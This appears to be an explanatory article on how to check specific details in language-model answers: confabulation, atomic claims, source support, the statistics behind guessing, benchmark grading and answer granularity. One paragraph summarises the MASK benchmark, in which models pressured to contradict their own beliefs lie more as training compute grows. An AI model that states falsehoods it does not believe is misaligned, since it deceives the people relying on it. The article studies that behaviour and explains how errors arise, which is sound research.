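# Checking numbers, dates, attributions and causal claims in the output of language models

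## What a specific claim is and what it means to check one

A specific claim is a statement that would still read well if one of its details, such as a number, date, name, source or cause, were swapped for another of the same kind. Large language models often get the gist of an answer right and a detail wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compared chatbots' short biographies with Wikipedia. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached, wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023; Wikipedia gave November 2020. It also wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was named his league's Pitcher of the Year; Wikipedia had Pitcher of the Week. Nothing in the wording of either sentence reveals the error. Checking a specific claim means finding evidence outside the answer that settles whether the detail is right.

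### Where the text comes from

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes which piece is likely to come next given the text so far, adds one, and repeats. Those likelihoods come from training on a very large body of text. According to the generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this kind of prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

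A closed-book answer draws only on what the model learned in training. Other answers also draw on text the model receives with the question, such as pages from a web search or documents from the user. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities separately, and a model's scores can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Opus correctly answered 30.6% of the closed-book questions and 73.2% of those for which it could search, though the two sets contain different questions, so the gap is not a clean measure of what search adds. Someone checking an answer written with search can usually open the pages behind it. A closed-book answer has no such pages, and the model produces any source it names through the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of the answer.

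### Confabulation, hallucination and lying

A confabulation is a plausible but false or unfounded statement that fills a gap in knowledge and is presented as fact. The word comes from medicine. *Cerebral localization of higher functions* recounts that between 1887 and 1891 Sergei Korsakoff described a disorder related to alcoholism in which patients quickly forgot recent events, kept older memories, and produced "pseudo-reminiscences". In 1901 Bonhoeffer identified a "confabulation of embarrassment", which, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, fills a gap in memory with real memories placed at the wrong time.

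These patients can be strikingly exact. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a man of 61, admitted to a London hospital in the early 2000s, who gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there two days. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years but answered "4 months" when asked how long. Asked how he then came to have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue, though neither he nor Kopelman's patient meant to deceive anyone.

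Bortolotti thinks a confabulation can be true and prefers to define it by its lack of grounding, since someone without access to the relevant evidence may still be right by accident. NIST defines confabulation in AI systems as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The definition also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts what the system wrote earlier, and NIST warns of invented citations that appear to justify an answer. The difference between the two definitions matters in practice because a check against the record catches only the guesses that are false, so a detail that passes may still have been a guess.

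The more common word for all this is hallucination. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They think confabulation better describes making things up from learned patterns, though they concede that fewer people know the word. Confabulation is also borrowed from psychiatry, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that language models resemble human confabulators only in their observable behaviour, the filling of gaps, while the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

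Hallucination is also a broader term. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates failures of factuality, where the output is wrong about the world, from failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the input. A summary can therefore be unfaithful to an article but factually correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, include statements that an expert judges unverified rather than false, if the model makes them without qualification. There is no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

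Even "confabulation" has conflicting technical senses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in generating the output. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues would call that same error a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on some attempts. They keep "confabulation" for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. Someone who sees only one answer cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to use the word broadly when checking that answer.

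*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. The researchers treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. They then pressure the model to state something different, for instance about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They measure honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

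So a neutral question may get the right figure from a model that lied, because the model could produce it all along, but a model that confabulated may have no right figure to give. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds a category from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, speech that is indifferent to truth, and includes in it partial truths that mislead. These are hard for a checker to catch because every detail in them may be correct. For an ordinary wrong date or name, the model's motive, if it has one, makes no difference to the check, because the record shows the right answer either way.

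### One sentence, five claims

The following sentence is invented, as are the trial, the researcher and the figure in it:

> A trial led by M. Keller, published in 2019, found that a walking programme cut hospital readmissions by 37%.

It is typical of what a model might write about recovery after a hospital stay, and it is hard to judge as a whole because it makes several claims that can each be right or wrong. An atomic claim is the smallest piece of a text that can be judged true or false by itself. Min and colleagues, who call these atomic facts, counted an average of 4.4 per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on a mixed sentence will be wrong about some of its claims.

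The Keller sentence yields five atomic claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Detail | Atomic claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | There was a trial of a walking programme that counted hospital readmissions | The published paper, or the trial's entry in a public register of trials |
| Name | M. Keller led that trial | The paper's author list and its account of who did what, or the lead investigator named in the register |
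| Date | The report of that trial appeared in 2019 | The journal's own record of publication |
| Number | In that trial, readmissions were 37% lower with the programme than without it | The results: how many patients each group had, and how many readmissions |
| Cause | The programme brought about the fall | The design of the trial, above all how patients came to be in one group or the other, together with other studies of the same question |

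Evidence is harder to find for the items further down the table. A library catalogue or a journal's website may settle the name and the date within minutes. Checking the number means opening the paper and reading the results. Checking the cause may take more than one document, since something other than the programme can explain a difference between two groups.

Software can now split a text into claims, but whoever does the splitting has to keep two things in mind. The first is that some claims matter more than others, and some depend on others. Min and colleagues score a text by dividing the number of supported facts by the number of all facts, which treats every fact as equally important. The Keller sentence would therefore score 80% whether only the year or only the causal claim was wrong. Yet the wrong causal claim could lead a hospital to spend money on a useless programme, while the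 wrong year would only make a citation inaccurate. And if there was no trial, the claims about who led it and when it was published must be wrong too.

Checking a claim also requires its context. "The figure is 37%" cannot be checked without knowing what it is 37% of and who is being compared. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, deal with this by adding the information a sentence takes from the surrounding text. "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the judges see only the full version.

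Without that step, a false text can pass because each of its claims checks out separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it, so the paragraph gets a perfect score even though no such person existed. The Keller sentence could fail in the same way. Suppose that M. Keller led a 2019 trial of a diet, and that a different team found 37% fewer readmissions after a walking programme. A careless checker will find a match for the name, the year and the number. This is why the claims in the table repeat the words "that trial".

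### Does the source exist, does it support the claim, is the claim true?

People who say they have "checked the reference" may mean that they confirmed the source exists, that they read it and found that it supports the claim, or that they satisfied themselves that the claim is true.

A source supports a claim when the source, read in context, states or implies it. Rashkin and colleagues test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. The source need not contain the exact words. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25, and a paper that prints only the number of patients and readmissions in each group may still support "37%". The test is not meant to show whether the source is right, so a supported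 claim can still be false. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between factuality, whether a claim is true, and attribution, whether the cited evidence entails it.

Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers. Two are impossible here, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. The Keller sentence could fit any of the other six.

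If a search finds no such trial because the model made it up, there is no longer any question of whether the trial supports the claim, or whether the name Keller and the date 2019 are correct for it. Whether walking programmes reduce readmissions remains an open question. They may well do so, and another team may have shown it. The invented citation removes the reason the sentence gave for believing in the effect, but does not show that there is no effect.

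Or the paper is real, Keller led the trial and the year is right, but the results section reports a fall of 17%, which doesn't support the number in the claim. This error is easy to miss because a link to a page on the right subject looks like confirmation. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports with citations from 14 models and found that the links nearly always worked and led to relevant pages. But the score for whether those pages supported the facts attributed to them ranged from 24% for the open model OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

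Suppose instead that the paper does report 37%, as the model wrote. The claim is then supported but may still be false. The team may have miscounted, a small trial may have produced a large difference by chance, or the patients in the walking group may have been healthier from the start. Min and colleagues found a minor real example. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director, and a sentence in Wikipedia said the same. That sentence was wrong. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed one award, and the news article that the sentence cited did not support it. Anyone who stopped at the matching sentence would have accepted the error. How far to trust a source is therefore a separate question from what it says, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) notes that researchers assess the two in separate lines of work.

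For some details, checking that the source supports a claim is nearly the same as checking that the claim is true. The paper is the best evidence of who wrote it, so a reader who finds Keller's name first in the author list has little more to check about authorship. For the 37% figure, whether the paper is enough depends on how the reader interprets the word "found". Read strictly, the sentence reports what one trial concluded, and the paper can settle that. Most readers will draw the broader conclusion that walking programmes cut readmissions by about a third, which Keller's paper alone cannot establish.

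## Why models guess at facts they have rarely seen

A model that lacks a fact often gives a precise wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation covers both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to answer questions well and avoid falsehoods. The team argues that pretraining produces guesses about certain facts even when the training text contains no errors, and that the guessing persists because of how developers grade models afterwards. The statistical half of the argument goes back to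 Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the whole argument for *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follows from a rule that a model can learn from examples and apply to comparisons nobody has written down. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the same kind of fact about other people. Their own example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone keyboard, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind from the same likelihoods will produce mostly false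 ones, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

A model can get an arbitrary fact right only by memorising it or by luck. Some of these facts, such as Einstein's birthday, appear constantly in the training text, while others may appear only once, in an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting. A fact that appears exactly once is a singleton, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

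The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text left out. This is the idea behind the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the notebook only once. The estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 20 in 100. A species recorded once could easily have been missed, so if many species were recorded only once, many others were probably missed.

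The same reasoning applies to birthdays as to birds. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays concern a person whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of new questions, drawn in the same proportions as the training text, will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model reproduces the patterns of its training text, where a date usually follows the words "was born on". So it supplies a date for these people too, with one chance in 365 of being right.

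### The theorem, with numbers

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts. Whatever the learning method, with a probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the set of answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in real text. A weather forecaster passes a similar test if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining keeps δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions, and if the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities up or down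 would improve them.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples that give a birthday, and 20 million of them are singletons. Then s is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only one million examples at the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound on the error rate falls to about 8%. The team's summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means errors on at least 20% of birthdays, is therefore an approximation for very large collections of text. It is a good approximation because the team also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about s, which means no more than 20.1% in the example with 100 million.

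The percentage is a share of answers, not of people. Well-known people account for most of the other 80% of questions, and the model may get all of those right while getting nearly every question about unknown people wrong.

The 2025 paper derives this result from a more general one about judging whether statements are true. Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a set probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues consider a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging this mixture, minus small corrections. Where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model misjudges half of them and is therefore wrong nearly always when it writes.

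### Where the argument stops

Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never invent anything. It would be a poor model of language, with a large δ, because people who write about birthdays seldom write "I don't know". The theorem therefore applies to base models, while the chatbots people use have had further training. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, and the version with further training was less so.

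The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training text. None of this is realistic, and the team expects models to make more errors where the assumptions fail.

The theorem gives no useful lower limit on the error rate for facts that appear many times. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, which makes the limit negative, and models rarely get them wrong. But neither repetition nor a learnable pattern guarantees accuracy. When the team asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model receives words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

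Invented references are harder to explain. A publication is usually mentioned in many places, including the author's web page and CV, library indexes and other papers' reference lists, so few references should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet fabricated references are among the best-known errors of language models, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model has limited room and has to store a great deal besides titles and authors. The *Nature* version likewise suggests that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles, even one built from the same training text. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Someone checking a citation may therefore find the wrong year or author even for a famous paper.

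### Experiments with controlled facts

People outside the developer can't easily count how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own data for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took film facts, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 statements. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That is about half the increase the singleton rate alone would suggest. The result is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

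They then trained four small language models further on invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made fewer false statements when it was lower.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training. The smallest model, T5-small, produced about 40% fewer false statements, probably because it wrote more often about the repeated facts and less often about facts that were rare in its training data. Its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about level, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. The method therefore makes freely generated text more accurate but does little for a user who asks about an obscure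 person.

The timing of the repetition also mattered. In two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design most current chatbots share, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. All four models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were simple and uniform. The experiments support the link between singletons and errors much better than they support repetition as a way to reduce errors. Still, they call into question the common practice of removing duplicates from training data, which turns repeated facts into singletons.

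### Asking about things that do not exist

The extreme case of a rare fact is one that never occurs. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The remaining terms refer to nothing, so Jung and Gonen could count any answer that did not decline the question as a hallucination.

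Models were more likely to treat an invented term as real when the question assumed it was. Six widely used open models did so in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the term existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a smaller set of invented terms, the rates were 6.3% and 41.6%. Larger models were not necessarily more reliable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained invented terms about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter one (50.9% against 26.4%).

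Models seem to respond to real but rare terms much as they do to invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, type of question and dataset. Refusals on invented terms correlated strongly with refusals on terms that appeared at most 15 times in the collection (0.777), but only weakly with refusals on terms that appeared at least 500 times (0.306). This suggests that a model that confidently explains invented terms will also seldom decline to explain rare ones. The comparison counted refusals, not errors, so it does not show that the answers about rare terms were wrong.

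A low rate of invented answers can also reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B invented answers only 7.3% of the time, but it also declined relatively often to answer questions about real, well-documented concepts. Even refusals can contain false information about something related, as Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they read. One model correctly responded that the Delta Air train crash was doubtful, but then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a plane in 2017.

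A web search found 4.6% of the "non-existent" terms checked, so some of them may exist, but removing these did not change the findings. Chatbots with web search often did better, probably because an empty results page is a strong hint that a term doesn't exist. A search for a rare term doesn't provide that hint if it returns a few loosely related pages.

### Why later training keeps the guessing

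Further training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and its expected score equals its probability of being right, so a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

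"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model mark each response out of 10. Under its marking guide, a response that admits ignorance might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, with 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison was due to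 abstaining rather than knowing less.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score for answering is then

> p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). For answering to be worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, L/(1 + L) must equal t, so L = t/(1 − t). The table applies this to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

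| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in *Nature*.)

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini's original answers would score about −5 points per 100 questions, and o4-mini's about −56. Kalai and colleagues say each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, so that models can adjust their answers as students do in exams. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

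Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, with no penalty mentioned, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy; GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared about the headline score would have left it out. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Stating the penalty was not enough by itself, since without the safeguard all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. A user who writes "only answer if you are 90% sure" therefore cannot assume that the answers meet that standard.

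### Objections to the account

Training can make a language model more or less likely to write "I don't know", as the gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows. This supports the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining. On this view, it computes the next piece of text, so rewards can change the style of what it writes but cannot stop it from generating. But "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and the grading argument does not require a model to choose anything. It is enough that developers keep the versions that score best.

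*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, that some rate of error is guaranteed and that benchmark grading amplifies it. OpenAI partly agrees, as it expects that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered. They still disagree about whether a model must get those questions wrong or can leave them unanswered.

Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not fully solve the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. They also concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a penalty for wrong answers is less like ordinary use than a test without one.

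None of these replies addresses the lack of direct evidence for the causal claim. It is easy to show that grading creates an incentive to guess, but how much of the guessing comes from grading is unknown. The natural way to find out would be to train the same model under two grading rules and count the errors afterwards. The experiment in *Nature* only compared the scores of finished models.

### Knowledge a model has but does not use

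A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the fact but fails to produce it. People do this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues take their term "semantic illusion" from this example, and distinguish these errors from ones that no rewording corrects.

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions, then repeated each one in up to 30 paraphrases that gave no hints, with several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable results. Of the questions the models had got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. They never answered another 2% correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once, and for the remaining 36% they did neither.

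The researchers then added an instruction that allowed the models to answer "I don't know". The share of persistent confident errors dropped from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. This fits the grading argument, since the models could often signal that a fact was missing once allowed to. The share of semantic illusions, where the models could have given the right answer, barely changed, at 64%.

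The label "within reach" is generous, though, because one right answer among many attempts was enough to earn it, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. For a typical question in that group, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Someone who rewords a question several times may get the right answer once among several wrong ones and be unable to tell which it is.

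The distinction still affects which methods can fix an error. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that supplied outside information did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20%. That rate is still low, probably because the information supplied often wasn't the fact the model lacked.

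The persistent errors that remained when the models were invited to answer "I don't know" were also hard to spot, and the seven uncertainty-based methods missed half of them. Methods based on hedging in the wording did worst, since a confident wrong answer contains none. Methods based on the model's internal activity did better, but a person reading a finished answer can't see that activity. Both models in this study are small, and the proportions may well differ in larger ones.

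## Why the guesses come out precise

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could give only the year. It would be right more often, because a specific claim implies its coarser versions. If Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, then he was also born in March 1879, in 1879 and in the 1870s. Each step adds dates that would make the claim true and removes none, so the probability can rise or stay level but cannot fall:

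> P(14 March 1879) ≤ P(March 1879) ≤ P(1879) ≤ P(1870s)

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the same argument with sets of statements. Many statements imply that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky, including that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. More statements imply a less specific answer, so the truth is more likely to be among them. The argument works only where the more specific claim implies the less specific one. "Born in 1880" is less specific than "born on 14 March 1879" but doesn't follow from it, and may be far less likely.

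Leaving out a detail can make an answer much more likely to be correct. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate this with a set of answers about Einstein's birth that disagree on the day and month but all give the year as 1879. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, report a real case. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 several times when Mark Bils was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

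### How people choose a level of detail

People often handle uncertainty by giving less precise estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is almost certain to be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness each add to an estimate's appeal.

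Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, tested how well people choose between a narrow answer and a wide one. Forty students answered 40 questions about quantities, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. They answered each question twice, once narrowly and once with a range on average five times as wide. Then they chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

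The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of their chosen answers were right. They had some sense of which details they knew. The narrow answer was right half the time when they chose it, but would have been right only 21% of the time on the questions where they chose the wide one.

A simple rule would produce roughly this behaviour: give the most specific answer you are, say, 90% sure of. A witness who can't put an accident at 5.17 may still be sure it happened between 5.00 and 5.30. The rule also explains an odd result that Goldsmith and colleagues recount from an earlier study of a filmed robbery. People were about 90% accurate when they described the film soon after watching it, and they were still about 90% accurate after 40 days because their descriptions had become less specific.

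People are still too precise on average. In a second experiment with 32 students, average confidence in the narrow answers was 45%, but only 28% were right. For the wide answers, confidence was 71% and 65% were right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a subject often give an answer they doubt, because any answer they could be sure of would be too vague to seem informative. They can avoid this if they are allowed to say "don't know".

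### Why models keep the detail

Language models adjust their level of detail much less. Yona and colleagues added coarser correct answers to the answer key for 12,452 factual questions. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, for example, the key accepted Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. If models often gave coarser answers, their scores should have risen sharply under the new key, but the scores rose only a little.

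The scores rose much more when the researchers sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common. With this method and the new key, accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points higher on average, and the gain was larger for rarely mentioned subjects. So a model may know something about an obscure person even when it gets the exact answer wrong. But part of the gain must come from coarse answers being easier to guess.

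One likely reason for the excess detail is the text that models learn from. Yona and colleagues conjecture that a model may favour fluent wording and familiar formats, such as a full date, over accuracy. The author of an encyclopedia entry gives a full date of birth after looking it up, and gives only the year if that is all they could find. A model trained on such entries copies their precision without the research that justified it.

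The grading incentive from the previous section also favors precise answers. If the answer key contains only a full date, "1958" scores no better than a wrong date, so only a full date can earn a point. Yona and colleagues give the example of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, whose headquarters are in London's Barbican Centre. "London" is correct, but it counts as wrong if the key lists only the Barbican. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) notes that instructions for people who rate chatbot answers have also told them to prefer specific ones. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the training text from that of the grading.

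Asking for a range instead of a single figure does not solve the problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and to give a range that they were 99% sure contained the answer. On average, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% certainty, and 64% when they asked for 99%. The models tested were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

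### What a detail is worth

To decide between a day and a year, one needs to know how much the extra detail is worth and how much an error costs. Ellinger and Groh score a correct date by how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

> score if correct = log(1,000 ÷ width) ÷ log(365,000)

The width is the length in years of the period the answer names. A day is 1/365 of a year, so a correct day scores log(365,000) ÷ log(365,000), or 1. A correct year scores log(1,000) ÷ log(365,000), or about 0.54. A month scores 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and "I don't know" scores 0.

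Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Score if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day | 60% | 1 | 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| The year | 95% | 0.54 | 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

The year is the better answer, and would remain so until confidence in the day passed 73%. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the day would score higher, at 0.60 to 0.51.

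A coarse answer also has to be more certain than a precise one to be worth giving, because it earns fewer points when right and loses as many when wrong. Under this formula, a day beats "I don't know" once it is more than 50% likely to be right, while a year must be more than 65% likely and a century more than 85%. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that the weights are a convention. The year alone may be useless to someone filling in a form that requires a full date of birth.

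### Training a model to stop at the year

Ellinger and Groh then tried to teach models this behaviour. They asked each of four models about the births and deaths of well-known people, and sampled 20 answers to each question. A program chose the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared. If 16 answers gave the year 1879 but no month appeared that often, the program chose 1879. If there was no such shared value, it chose "I don't know".

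The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on answers that gave only the shared value, and on a few examples about other subjects, such as who founded a company. After fine-tuning, a model has to produce an answer at the right level in one attempt, without the 20 samples. The method does not use the correct date to choose the shared value, so for births and deaths it teaches a model to report what it gives consistently, not new facts.

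The film director David Lean died on 16 April 1991. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B gave 20 April. All 20 of its sampled answers agreed on April 1991, and after fine-tuning it answered "April 1991".

The table shows results, in points per 100 questions, for people the models had not seen in fine-tuning. For places, the levels of precision run from continent to city. For the columns headed "one level", the researchers shortened all the original model's answers to the same level, such as the year, and picked the level that scored best on the test. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could know the best level in advance.

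| Model | Dates: original | Dates: one level | Dates: fine-tuned | Places: original | Places: one level | Places: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
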